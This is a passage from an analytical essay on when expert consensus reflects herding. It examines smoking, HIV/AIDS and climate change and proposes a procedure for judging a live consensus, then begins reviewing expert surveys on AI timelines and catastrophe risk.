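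A critic can trace the sources experts relied on, and ask each expert when they formed their view and what evidence they had read by then. A critic can also compare experts who have had little contact, such as those who work in different countries or publish in different languages. If they reach the same verdict from the same data, that is evidence against copying, though the data may have misled them all. Comparing signed statements with anonymous surveys can reveal whether experts privately doubt a view they publicly support, as they would in a reputational cascade.

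The best test would be an experiment on the experts. A researcher could ask for their views on a fairly new question, tell them what ten colleagues think, and ask again. A change of mind would not prove herding, because colleagues' opinions are evidence too. So the researcher would also tell a random half of the experts that all ten colleagues had relied on the same study. If those experts weigh opinions properly, they should change their views much less than the other half. If they changed their views just as much, they would be counting one study ten times.

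## Consensuses accused of herding that held up

Critics have also made the charge of herding against consensuses that were right. In the disputes over smoking, HIV and climate change, experts did put pressure on dissenters or announce a conclusion early. The consensuses examined so far all failed at least in part, but signs of herding in their records may not explain why.

### Smoking and lung cancer

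In 1950 the British researchers Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill reported that lung cancer patients in London hospitals were more likely to smoke than other patients. By 1957 an American study group had declared that the evidence established cigarettes as a cause "beyond a reasonable doubt", according to *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer*.

Ronald Fisher, who had devised much of modern statistics, thought this was propaganda. In letters reprinted in *Smoking. The Cancer Controversy* (Fisher, 1959), he accused the other side of a "studied avoidance" of alternative explanations. He proposed that early cancer might irritate the lungs and make people want to smoke, or that the same genes might incline people both to smoke and to get cancer. In German data on male twins, 12 of 51 identical pairs had distinctly different smoking habits, compared with 16 of 31 non-identical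 pairs. He was right that genes influence smoking.

The most awkward evidence Fisher raised against the consensus came from Doll and Hill's patients. If smoke in the lungs causes cancer, smokers who inhale should get lung cancer more often. But among the male smokers, about 62% of the lung cancer patients inhaled, compared with 68% of the other patients. Fisher asked why Doll and Hill had not told the world that inhaling prevents cancer. He also pointed out that lung cancer was rising faster in men, although smoking had increased much more among women.

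Joseph Berkson, a statistician at the Mayo Clinic, objected to how researchers chose their subjects. Hospital patients are not typical of the general population, and even a study that follows healthy people can produce a false link if both smoking and illness affect who takes part. He was also suspicious that smoking seemed to be linked to so many different diseases.

A few of the six signs were present. The 1957 declaration looks like early closure, and Fisher had to press for the inhaling figures. But there was no shared source, because teams in several countries had found the link with different methods. Dissent also carried little penalty, since the *British Medical Journal* and *Nature* printed Fisher's letters and the tobacco industry retained him as a consultant.

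In 1959 Jerome Cornfield and five colleagues answered the critics in detail. They pointed out that Berkson's bias should fade as a study goes on and people who were healthy at the start fall ill, but the difference in death rates persisted. They also worked out what a hidden cause such as Fisher's gene would have to be like. Suppose smoking is harmless, and a gene multiplies the risk of lung cancer by *R*. If a share *s* of smokers and a share *n* of non-smokers carry the gene, smokers' risk divided by non-smokers' risk is:

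[1 + *s*(*R* − 1)] / [1 + *n*(*R* − 1)]

This can never exceed *s*/*n*, however large *R* is. Smokers had about nine times the risk of non-smokers, so the gene would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers. If 90% of smokers carried it, no more than 10% of non-smokers could. Fisher's twin data did not show a difference anywhere near that large.

Genes also could not explain why lung cancer had become so much more common within a few decades. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* argues that it was this trend that discredited Fisher's hypothesis in the 1950s. The most direct test compared identical twins in pairs where only one twin smoked. It found more lung cancer in the smokers, but it was not published until 1996.

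Fisher had already argued that smoking couldn't explain the trend either, because of the difference between men and women. The delay between starting to smoke and developing lung cancer explains that difference. In the standard model described by Peto (1976), in *The Biology of Cancer*, risk rises with the fourth or fifth power of the time since a person started smoking, so someone who started 40 years ago has 16 to 32 times the risk of someone who started 20 years ago. Men took up cigarettes around the First World War and women about 30 years later. Burch (1977), in *The Biology of Cancer*, objected that the recorded increases in the two sexes had happened at the same time. Better diagnosis could explain some of that, since it would raise both sexes' figures at once. The delay also implied that women's rates would rise much further, and by the late 1980s lung cancer was killing more American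 women than breast cancer was.

Some of the people who found the link between smoking and lung cancer had expected or wanted a different answer. Doll at first suspected the tar on new roads. *How can a top scientist be so confidently wrong?* (2022) reports that cigarette executives were withholding "tons of evidence" that their product caused cancer. It also reports the historian Robert Proctor's view that Fisher was naive, not dishonest. The inhaling result remained odd, but most later studies found more lung cancer among people who said they inhaled.

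### HIV and AIDS

Peter Duesberg, a Berkeley virologist who had co-discovered the first cancer gene, argued in 1987 that HIV does not cause AIDS. He came to believe that the virus was harmless and that recreational drugs and AZT, the first drug doctors used against HIV, caused AIDS in America and Europe.

Duesberg's complaint about conformity had some substance. *Think Out of the Box, Think Out of the Eye* (Pichi, Romani and colleagues, 2014) points out that the US health secretary announced in April 1984 that scientists had found the virus responsible for AIDS, before any American study of it had been published. In *HIV and AIDS* (1994), the mathematician Serge Lang complained about science by press release. According to Discover's *AIDS "Dissident" Seeks Redemption ... and a Cure for Cancer*, Duesberg said that no public funder had turned him down in the 23 years before his HIV paper. Afterwards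 he became a pariah, and more than 20 of his proposals failed. Richard Horton, the editor of *The Lancet*, thought Duesberg was wrong about HIV but called the way he was treated an "ideological assassination" in *The New York Review of Books* in 1996.

Duesberg's best scientific argument was that the link between HIV and AIDS was circular, because the definition of AIDS guaranteed a perfect correlation between the two. Doctors diagnosed AIDS when a patient had both antibodies to HIV and one of about thirty older diseases, so a tuberculosis patient was diagnosed with AIDS only if they had the antibodies.

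Researchers could get round this by counting deaths from any cause. Many people with haemophilia, a bleeding disorder, had caught HIV from contaminated clotting products. Horton reported the British figures for severe haemophilia in The New York Review of Books:

| Patients | Years | Deaths per 1,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1977–84 | 8 |
| Without HIV | 1985–92 | 8 |
| With HIV | 1991–92 | 81 |

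Duesberg himself accepted haemophilia as the best test, according to AIDSTruth's *Science Magazine Special News Report*, a summary of a 1994 inquiry by the journal *Science*. He blamed proteins in the clotting products, but patients were already using those products in the years when only 8 in 1,000 died.

Horton's reply to Duesberg in The New York Review of Books added a study of 180 HIV-infected men in Pittsburgh, which measured the virus itself instead of antibodies. The quarter of the men with the least virus in their blood at the start survived for about 10 years. Survival in the other quarters fell as the amount of virus rose, to 9.5, 7.4 and 5.1 years. If HIV were harmless, the amount in the blood should not predict death so well.

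Treatment was the most important test, because the two sides expected opposite results. Duesberg called AZT "AIDS by prescription". If he was right, giving patients more antiviral drugs should have killed more of them. From 1996 doctors combined several drugs, including new ones that block an enzyme the virus needs to reproduce. In 1997 American deaths from AIDS fell by almost half.

Scientists therefore did settle the question early, and dissenters did suffer for their views. The pressure has continued. According to *Retraction* (2019), a public health journal relabelled a dissenting 2014 article as opinion after complaints, then withdrew it in 2019. But scientists did consider Duesberg's objections. *The Lancet* printed five of his letters on the subject in 1992 and 1993 alone, and Horton credited him with seeing early that HIV does not simply kill immune cells directly.

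Kary Mullis, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, told Times Higher Education that no one could show him a paper establishing HIV as the probable cause of AIDS. Harris (1994) answered in *The AIDS Heresies* by reviewing many kinds of evidence. The lack of a single founding paper doesn't weaken a consensus supported by many kinds of evidence. If the consensus rested on one paper, the experts' views would all depend on the same source.

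Acting on the dissent did harm in South Africa. In 1999 President Thabo Mbeki refused to provide AZT and then questioned whether HIV caused AIDS. He invited Duesberg and other dissenters to debate the question with HIV scientists in May 2000. His government also restricted the use of a donated drug that protects babies from infection.

Chigwedere, Seage and colleagues (2008), in *Estimating the Lost Benefits of Antiretroviral Drug Use in South Africa*, compared the treatment people received with what they thought the country could have provided, starting at 5% of those in need in 2000 and reaching 50% in 2005. In 2005, 320,000 people died of AIDS and only 23% of those in need got treatment. The 27-point shortfall, applied to those deaths, gives 86,400 people. Over the six years, they estimated that the shortfall led to about 334,000 early deaths, with an average of 6.7 years of life lost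 per person, and to another 35,000 babies being born with HIV. The estimate of deaths depends mainly on how much treatment was feasible. If coverage could have reached only 40%, it falls to about 227,000, and at 70% it rises to about 503,000. Neighbouring Botswana reached 85%, so the main estimate is probably not too high.

### Human-caused climate change

In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews research for governments, concluded that greenhouse gases from human activity had very likely caused most of the warming since the mid-20th century. Judith Curry, a climate scientist, called this a manufactured consensus in *Climate change* (2012). She argued that the IPCC's search for agreement hid uncertainty and gave its scientists a reason to protect their earlier statements. Curry (2016) added that most scientists who answer surveys on the subject have not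 studied the causes of warming themselves and rely on the existence of a consensus.

D. Ryan Brumberg and Matthew Brumberg, whom Curry quotes at length, make the boldest version of the charge. They argue that experts should disagree more when a theory is harder to test. Climate predictions are very hard to test, yet about 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing warming. The Brumbergs conclude that this agreement is "evidence of a lack of evidence".

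The 97% figure is the share of scientists who answered yes to a yes-or-no question, so it doesn't support the accusation that their estimates were suspiciously close. Their estimates of the warming varied widely. For decades, the usual range for the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide was about 1.5 to 4.5°C.

Other signs of herding were easier to find. Supporters of the consensus often called their opponents "deniers", which made dissent unpleasant. Caveats were also lost, and in one bad case the IPCC warned in its 2007 report that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. It had taken the claim from a campaign group's report, which was citing a magazine article, and it withdrew the claim in 2010. It is less clear which way conformity pushed the main conclusions. In *Re-evaluating the manufacture of the climate consensus*, Curry (2019) notes that Michael Oppenheimer and Naomi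 Oreskes, who accept the consensus, also criticise the search for agreement, but think scientists have underestimated the warming.

Richard Muller, a physicist at Berkeley, doubted the temperature records and founded a project called Berkeley Earth to check them. Part of the money came from a foundation of Charles Koch, whose company refines oil. Muller (2012), in *The Conversion of a Climate-Change Skeptic*, describes how the team dealt with the sceptics' objections:

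| Objection | Test |
|---|---|
| Growing cities had warmed the thermometers | Repeat the analysis with rural stations only |
| Earlier teams had selected fewer than 20% of the stations | Use nearly all of them |
| Many stations were of poor quality | Analyse good and poor stations separately |
| Researchers had adjusted the data by hand | Automate the whole process |

None of these problems had distorted the result. Land temperatures had risen by about 0.8°C in 50 years, much as earlier researchers had said. Muller had never rejected climate science as a whole, according to *Climate change and Watts watch* (2011), so he was testing it more as a doubter than as an opponent. He still thought that much of what people blamed on climate change was exaggerated or wrong.

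Muller's evidence about the cause of the warming was weaker. His team found that the temperature curve matched carbon dioxide better than solar activity or anything else they tried, but he admitted that a good match doesn't prove causation. Curry, who had advised the project, found this method far too simple. Temperatures in the upper atmosphere are better evidence. A brighter sun should warm the upper layers as well as the surface, but climate modellers calculated in the 1960s that extra carbon dioxide would warm the surface and cool the upper layers. Satellites and weather balloons later recorded that cooling.

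Old climate projections provide another test, because their makers could not have adjusted them to fit later temperatures. In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, Hausfather, Drake and colleagues checked 17 projections from the 1970s onwards. Ten matched the warming that followed, four were too high and three were too low.

A projection can miss because the model is bad or because people emit more or less than its makers assumed. To separate the two, the researchers calculated how strongly each model responded to forcing, the extra energy that greenhouse gases and other human influences add to the climate system:

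response = 3.7 × warming / increase in forcing

The 3.7 is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide, in watts per square metre, so the result is the warming that would accompany a doubling. Suppose a model assumed that forcing would rise by 2 and projected 1°C of warming, but forcing actually rose by 1.5 and the world warmed by 0.75°C. The projection was a third too high, but the result is 1.85°C in both cases, so the model's physics was sound. On this measure, 14 of the 17 projections matched observations.

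That is a good record, though some of the early successes were partly luck. Several models from the 1970s left out the time it takes to heat the oceans, which made their projected warming too fast. They also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made it too slow, and the two errors roughly cancelled.

### What a debunking argument can establish

A charge of herding is a debunking argument, which claims that a belief loses support because of how people came to hold it. A small calculation shows how much support such a charge can remove.

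Suppose someone starts with even odds on a claim, and direct evidence then makes it 10 times as likely to be true as false. A hundred experts also agree with the claim. If their opinions were independent, their agreement would multiply the odds by another 20, to 200 to 1. But suppose the experts would have agreed whether or not the claim was true. Then their agreement adds nothing, and the odds return to 10 to 1, so the claim is still about 91% likely. Someone who had only the experts' word would go from 20 to 1 back to even odds. Neither person has been given a reason to think the claim is false.

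*How we fool ourselves. Part II* (2021) makes the sound version of this argument about climate science, which is that when strong incentives favour a conclusion, a consensus on it is almost inevitable and "therefore all but meaningless". The Brumbergs' slogan suggests something stronger, that close agreement counts against a theory. That would be true only if experts were more likely to agree on a theory when it is false than when it is true, and pressure to conform doesn't normally have that effect. When the Brumbergs ask whether their argument means climate change isn't happening, they answer "Not necessarily".

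Herding can also affect the direct evidence. Curry cites the philosopher Thomas Kelly, who argues that an existing belief can skew the evidence people later collect in favour of that belief. If contrary results stay unpublished for years, as in the Minnesota diet trial, or nobody funds the search for them, as with neural networks, the 10 in the calculation is too high. A critic who suspects this has to look for the missing studies or redo the work, as Muller did.

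### Herding among dissenters

Dissenters can copy one another too. In *Mutually Assured Delusion (MAD)*, Curry (2013) listed Janis's eight symptoms of groupthink and asked readers on different sides of the climate debate whether they recognised any group they knew in them.

*HIV Denial in the Internet Era* traces the HIV dissenters' arguments to a shared source, Duesberg's papers. Smith (2024), in *HIV Denial in the COVID Era*, shows how the arguments spread. The activist Christine Maggiore, who had tested positive for HIV, met Duesberg in 1994 and eventually decided that her result was wrong. Both of them influenced President Mbeki. The journalist Celia Farber repeated Duesberg's claims in *Harper's Magazine*, and Robert F. Kennedy Jr. quoted him and Maggiore approvingly in a 2021 book, although Kennedy says he believes HIV is a cause of AIDS. An outsider could have mistaken Maggiore, Mbeki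 and Farber for independent doubters. Hehlmann (2026) writes in *Prof. Peter Duesberg*, an admiring obituary, that Duesberg never did experiments on AIDS.

Over 5,000 scientists and doctors signed a declaration in 2000 that HIV causes AIDS, but most of them were relying on the same research, so their signatures added little to it. The haemophilia death rates refute Duesberg, and Cornfield's arithmetic refutes Fisher's theory about genes. Tracing the dissent to Duesberg doesn't show that he was wrong, and neither does Fisher's work for the tobacco industry show that his theory was.

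Money can also keep dissenters in agreement with one another. The philosopher Neil Levy argues that there are "buckets of money" for people willing to take a contrarian position on climate, and that this money distorts public opinion more than it distorts the science.

Some climate sceptics also rejected or left out contrary results. The blogger Anthony Watts promised in March 2011 to accept whatever Berkeley Earth found, then rejected its findings that October. The columnist Christopher Booker accused climate scientists of groupthink in FEE's *Groupthink on Climate Change Ignores Inconvenient Facts* (2018). He cited a lack of warming after 1998 as evidence against their models, but did not mention that 2014, 2015 and 2016 had each set a new temperature record.

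## Which signs separate the failures from the successes

Experts on smoking, HIV and climate change showed some signs of herding and were still right. A sign is therefore useful only if it turns up more often when experts are wrong than when they are right.

In the table, "before" means evidence of the sign existed before anyone knew the outcome. "After" means the evidence comes only from later inquiries, interviews or recollections. "Absent" means nobody has produced good evidence of the sign, though it may still have been present.

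| Case | Result | Shared source | Lost caveats | Costly dissent | Neglected contrary results | Early closure | Suspicious closeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overpopulation | Partly failed | Before | Absent | Absent | Before | Before | Absent |
| Iraq's weapons | Failed | Before, in secret | Before, in secret | After, disputed | Before | After | Absent |
| Dietary fat | Partly failed | Before | Before | Before | Before | Before | Absent |
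| Economics before 2008 | Failed | After | After | Before, at the IMF | Before | After | After |
| Neural networks | Failed | Absent | After | Before | After | Before | Absent |
| Smoking | Held up | Absent | Absent | Absent | Before | Before | Absent |
| HIV | Held up | Absent | Absent | Before | Absent | Before | Absent |
| Climate change | Held up | Absent | Before | Before | Absent | Absent | Absent |

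The overpopulation row covers the claim that population growth would hold back poor countries, because experts never agreed that famine was certain. Neural networks fell out of favour twice, so the outcome listed for them is the revival that ended each period. Some entries are close calls, such as Rajan's warning before 2008, which was more an argument than a result. A stricter critic would leave it out.

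Costly dissent and early closure are common in both groups. Dissent was costly in four of the five failures and two of the three successes, and experts closed the question early in all five failures and two of the successes. Three other signs lean towards the failures:

- shared source: four failures, no successes
- neglected contrary results: five failures, one success
- lost caveats: four failures, one success

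Lost caveats distinguish the failures from the successes less well than they seem to. If only the "before" entries count, lost caveats appear in two of five failures and one of three successes, which is hardly a difference. Suspiciously close estimates appear only once, in the recollections of IMF staff, partly because few of these experts gave comparable numerical estimates.

Eight cases are too few to prove any of this. If four of the eight had a sign that was unrelated to failure, all four would be failures about 7% of the time by luck, and testing six signs gives six chances of such a coincidence. The cases also aren't a random sample. Critics made the failures famous as examples of herding, and the successes are included because dissenters complained about their treatment, which probably makes penalties for dissent look more common among sound consensuses than they are.

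### What knowing the outcome does to judgment

Most people who described these cases already knew how they ended. In 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff tested how much knowing the outcome matters. In the first experiment in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of the original paper, students in Israel read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as Britain's war with the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. One group didn't learn the outcome. Four other groups each read a different outcome, presented as the true one. Everyone then estimated the chances of all four outcomes from the facts in the passage.

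In one version, with 20 students in each group, those who didn't know the outcome gave a British victory a 34% chance, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57%. Students who didn't know the outcome gave a Gurkha victory a 21% chance, while those who had read that the Gurkhas won gave it 38%. Across the events, reporting an outcome raised its estimated chance in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

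The outcome also changed which facts seemed important. The passage mentioned that British officers learned caution only after sharp defeats. Students who believed the British had won rated this fact's relevance at 5.8 on average on a seven-point scale, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.1. A historian searching the files after a disaster faces the same problem, because a footnote that would have meant little at the time now looks like a warning.

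Trying to ignore the outcome hardly helped. When Fischhoff asked 80 other students to answer as if they didn't know what had happened, the average effect was still 9.2 points. In a third experiment, students guessed how people who didn't know the outcome had answered, which is close to what a historian does. Knowing the outcome raised their guesses by 8.7 points.

Attempts to replicate Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, lists one success, from 2021 with 890 participants, and two failures, from 2024 and 2025. The effect is probably real, but it may be less dependable than Fischhoff's results suggest.

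A bad result can also make a decision look badly reasoned, even to people who know the exact odds. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania 15 short medical cases. In one, a bypass operation would raise the life expectancy of a 55-year-old man with a heart condition from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician decided to go ahead. Students rated the quality of that decision from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 0.85 when they read that the operation had succeeded and −0.05 when they read that the man had died. Across all the matched cases, ratings averaged 0.70 higher when the outcome was a success.

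The students saw both versions of each case, and many remembered and repeated their earlier answer, so the experiment probably understated the effect. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version, and found a larger difference. The difference appeared even among participants who said the outcome shouldn't count.

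Baron and Hershey accept that a bad outcome can be fair evidence of bad thinking when outsiders don't know what the decision maker knew. This reason for judging the thinking by its outcome is weaker for the Iraq Estimate, because investigators could read most of what the analysts had read.

### Inquiries follow failures

All eight "after" entries in the table belong to failures. The failed consensuses may have had more hidden faults, but investigators also looked much harder for faults in them. The inquiries into the Iraq Estimate and the IMF took place only because something had gone wrong. Baron and Hershey remark that governments don't usually set up inquiries into policies that turn out well.

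Research on groupthink also has few successes to compare with the failures. *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) reports that Janis developed the theory from four disasters and contrasted them with only two successes, the Marshall Plan and the Cuban missile crisis. Most later case studies also examined decisions that had gone wrong.

McCauley argued that Kennedy's advisers showed groupthink in the missile crisis too, even though it is counted as a success, because they quickly settled on a tough military response and only later chose a blockade carefully. *Groupthink, Bay of Pigs, and Watergate Reconsidered* (1998) points out that President Nixon's advisers, a standard example of groupthink, came close to succeeding.

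The signs are also flexible enough for researchers to disagree about a single case. Esser describes two studies of President Carter's failed attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran. One found all eight of Janis's symptoms, but the other, which used a more systematic method, found that the decision didn't fit the pattern.

Better studies include successes from the start. Esser reports that Herek, Janis and Huth scored 19 international crises for seven faults in American decision-making, and scored the outcomes separately. Crises with more of these faults tended to end worse for the United States.

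Peterson, Owens and colleagues (1998), in *Group Dynamics in Top Management Teams*, compared the leaders of seven large companies when each company was succeeding and when it was failing. The groupthink model described the failing teams fairly well. But successful teams were also close-knit and had strong, opinionated leaders, and unsuccessful ones sometimes argued until they split into factions.

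For scientific consensuses, a researcher could pick claims at random from old textbooks and have people record which signs each consensus showed, without knowing which claims had held up. That would give a much better estimate of how common each sign is among sound consensuses.

### How far one sign should move an opinion

Suppose one consensus in ten turns out to be wrong, and dissenters faced penalties in 80% of the wrong ones and 60% of the sound ones. These rates and the others below are illustrative, because nobody knows the real ones.

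Out of 1,000 consensuses, 100 would be wrong and 900 sound. A critic would find penalties for dissent in 80 of the wrong ones and 540 of the sound ones. Only 80 of those 620 are wrong, so finding such penalties raises the chance that a consensus is wrong from 10% to about 13%. Someone who read only inquiries into failures would see penalties for dissent in four cases out of five and might think they were much stronger evidence of failure.

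The result depends heavily on how often sound consensuses have the sign:

| Wrong consensuses that have the sign | Sound consensuses that have it | Chance of being wrong if it is present | Chance of being wrong if it is absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 13% | 5% |
| 80% | 20% | 31% | 3% |
| 80% | 5% | 64% | 2% |

The eight cases are too few to fill in the second column. None of the three successes depended on a shared source, but even if half of all sound consensuses did, there would be a one in eight chance that none of three chosen at random did.

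A critic who finds several signs also has to ask whether they are independent evidence. A sign that is four times as common among wrong consensuses as among correct ones multiplies the odds of failure by 4. If the odds start at 1 to 9, two independent signs of that strength would raise them to 16 to 9, or a 64% chance of failure.

But two signs often have one cause. The organisers of the 1984 cholesterol conference chose a panel that left the sceptics' doubts out of its report, so contrary results and caveats disappeared together. Suppose 90% of the wrong consensuses with the first sign also have the second, as do 60% of the sound ones with the first sign. The second sign multiplies the odds of error by only 1.5, raising them from 4 to 9 (31%) to 6 to 9 (40%). If the two signs always occurred together, the second would add nothing and the chance of error would stay at 31%. Multiplying by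 4 twice would be the same mistake as counting experts with correlated errors as if they were independent.

### When agreement is a sign of knowledge

In *Our Knowledge of the Past*, the philosopher Aviezer Tucker gives three conditions under which a consensus deserves trust: nobody coerced the group, the group is large, and its members are so varied that no shared interest or bias could explain their agreement. People who accept evolution, for example, include atheists and believers of many faiths, so religion can't be the reason they agree. Agreement among four specialists is much weaker evidence if one is a professor and the others are her assistant, her former student and a junior colleague who needs her vote for tenure.

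Boaz Miller objects in *When is consensus knowledge based?* that varied people can arrive at the same wrong answer for different reasons. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, most doctors believed that excess acid caused stomach ulcers. A prominent scientist had published an apparent refutation of the theory that bacteria caused them. Physiologists thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to survive. Drug companies had little reason to support a theory that would replace years of antacids with one course of antibiotics. In 1984 Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacteria to support the bacterial theory, and later shared a Nobel Prize for the discovery.

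Tucker thinks so many separate biases are unlikely to favor the same view, but he counts only complete agreement as a consensus. Miller answers that real consensuses nearly always have a few dissenters, and that allowing for them makes a coincidence much more likely. If each of 100 experts independently has a 95% chance of accepting a view, all 100 will accept it less than 1% of the time, but more than 90 will accept it about 97% of the time.

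Coercion is also a matter of degree. Soviet biologists who rejected Trofim Lysenko's theory of how organisms adapt risked being sent to a labour camp, so other biologists' agreement with it was worthless as evidence. Peter Duesberg lost his grants after denying that HIV causes AIDS, but the consensus that it does was still right.

Miller proposes three other conditions, and thinks a consensus is more trustworthy the more fully it meets all of them:

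- The experts mean the same things by their main terms and share standards of evidence. Miller cites an account of the 1994 UN population conference in Cairo, where delegates agreed on a text partly because they could each read terms such as "family planning" in their own way.
- Several kinds of evidence appear to agree, and nobody is ignoring or suppressing evidence against the view.
- The experts are socially varied, for instance in their employers, funding and backgrounds.

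Miller adds the condition about social variety because evidence can look varied and still have one origin. Suppose that population studies and laboratory work both suggested that passive smoking doesn't cause lung cancer, but tobacco companies had paid for all of it. The funding would then explain the agreement better than the truth of the claim would.

Miller's later review, *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*, describes an objection from another philosopher, Stegenga. He thinks more rigorous ways of assessing evidence could control bias without social variety, and that too much variety can make it harder to hold everyone to the same standard. Varied evidence is also hard for outsiders to check, because anyone who could tell whether all the evidence really agreed would hardly need the experts. But most outsiders can at least find out how many separate methods and teams support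 a claim, and who paid for them. That is probably the most useful of these checks, because varied evidence is roughly the opposite of a shared source, which was the only sign found in most of the failures and none of the successes.

In *Consensus in Science*, Solomon (2001) doubts that consensus deserves special standing, because science has often progressed without it. Even if she is right, people who can't assess the evidence themselves still have to decide how much to trust the experts who agree.

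### A procedure for a live consensus

Hindsight can't mislead someone judging a current consensus. The checks on evidence come first because they seem to separate failures from successes better than the checks on how experts treat one another.

1. Write down the exact claim, who accepts it and how confident they are.
2. Trace the claim back to the original evidence, and count the separate methods, data sets and funders.
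3. List the contrary results, and check whether experts have answered them or only ignored them.
4. Compare recent summaries with the early papers, and note any caveats that have disappeared.
5. Decide what test could show that the consensus is wrong, and find out whether anyone has run it.
6. Find out what dissent costs, and compare what experts sign with what they say anonymously.
7. For each sign, estimate how often sound consensuses have it too. Treat signs with the same cause as one sign, and lower confidence in the experts' agreement accordingly.
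8. Put the dissenters through the same checks, and then weigh the direct evidence for each side.

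## What experts agree on about AI risk

Both sides of the argument about AI risk appeal to expert opinion. People who are worried cite a survey in which half of AI researchers put the chance of human extinction, or something similar, at 5% or more. Sceptics cite another in which about 3% of researchers named it as their main worry. Both figures are accurate. As with overpopulation, people are running several claims together:

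- AI will soon match human experts at most work.
- AI catastrophe is possible.
- AI catastrophe is likely.
- The danger deserves action from governments now.

The estimates also come from different groups, who had different disasters in mind. The table lists the main estimates, newest first. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts, mostly about world politics.

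| When | Who answered | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2026 | AI experts on a standing forecasting panel | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | Median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |
| February 2026 | 59 leading figures in AI safety | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 | Median 25% |
| September–November 2025 | 272 specialists in AI risk | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm, by 2030 | Mean 21.5% for the highest of 24 risks |
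| Autumn 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, at any time | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| 2023 | 22 people who disagreed about AI risk | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% among the concerned, 0.12% among the sceptics |
| June–October 2022 | AI experts and superforecasters in a tournament | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | Medians 3% and 0.38% |

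### How soon AI will match human experts

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and superforecasters. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's April and May views on artificial general intelligence (AGI). The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that beats nine out of ten professionals at almost all the tasks in every desk job, for no more than five times the cost.

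The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert thought it as likely to come before 2050 as after. Together, these answers imply about a 40% chance by 2050, so they are not a prediction that AGI will exist by then. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance before 2100, but their midpoint year was 2047.

Most of the experts surveyed expect AI to match people this century, but they disagree about whether it will be soon. The 59 AI safety leaders gave even odds of AGI by 2033, while AI researchers in the 2023 survey gave even odds of human-level machines by 2047. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the researchers' median moved by more than 69 years when they were asked about the full automation of labour instead. If machines could do every task better and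 more cheaply than people, they could presumably do every job too, so the two answers should have been close.

### How likely a catastrophe is

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a May and June 2026 survey that asked the institute's panel how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe by 2100, defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert's estimate was 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and 10% if by then it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work. These are not estimates of extinction, since humanity could recover from such a loss. People therefore disagree about the likelihood of catastrophe partly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. The panel thought smaller disasters were much more likely. Experts gave a 62% chance, and superforecasters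 70%, that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports far higher numbers from a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Over three rounds between September and November 2025, 272 specialists gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years, assuming nobody took new measures against them. Five stayed above 10% even if governments and companies made pragmatic efforts to reduce them.

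This is weaker evidence about AI catastrophe than it looks, because the definition of "catastrophic" included a financial loss of $100 billion or a worldwide loss of privacy, as well as a million deaths. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel put the chance of AI killing a tenth of humanity by 2030 at between 0.08% and 1%, depending on the speed of progress. The broader definition probably explains much of the gap.

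The Delphi figures are also averages, which a few high answers can pull up. If nine experts say 2% and one says 82%, the average is 10%, though nobody gave an answer close to that. Saeri and colleagues found that the specialists disagreed most about the probability of the catastrophic outcomes. They caution in a footnote that the figures summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the team's own summary page, omits this caution from a headline stating that 18 of 24 risk areas "carry" at least a 10% probability of catastrophe.

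Participants had to have worked on AI risk or governance for two years or published on it at least three times, so they were not a cross-section of AI experts. Of the participants, 163 came from the 826 invitations the team could track, and some of the others volunteered. Each person rated only the risks they knew about, so some risks had as few as 34 raters. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such a survey, and who rate their own specialities, may be unusually worried.

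A Delphi study could also produce herding, because it shows people what everyone else thinks, although anonymity removes most of the social pressure. To see how much the group's answers influenced people, one would compare the spread of estimates in September and November. The paper's main results don't include that comparison, but the team has made its data public. The comparison would need to include only the 214 people who finished all three rounds, because if people with unusual views were more likely to drop out, the spread would shrink without anyone changing their mind. The survey also pre-filled each person's earlier answers, which probably encouraged people to keep them.

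### Who answers, and what they are asked

The best-known figure, the 5% median, comes from the 2023 survey by AI Impacts, a research group. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that the survey went to about 20,000 researchers and that 2,778 took part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, declined after reading the questions because he thought many of them assumed a doomer's point of view.

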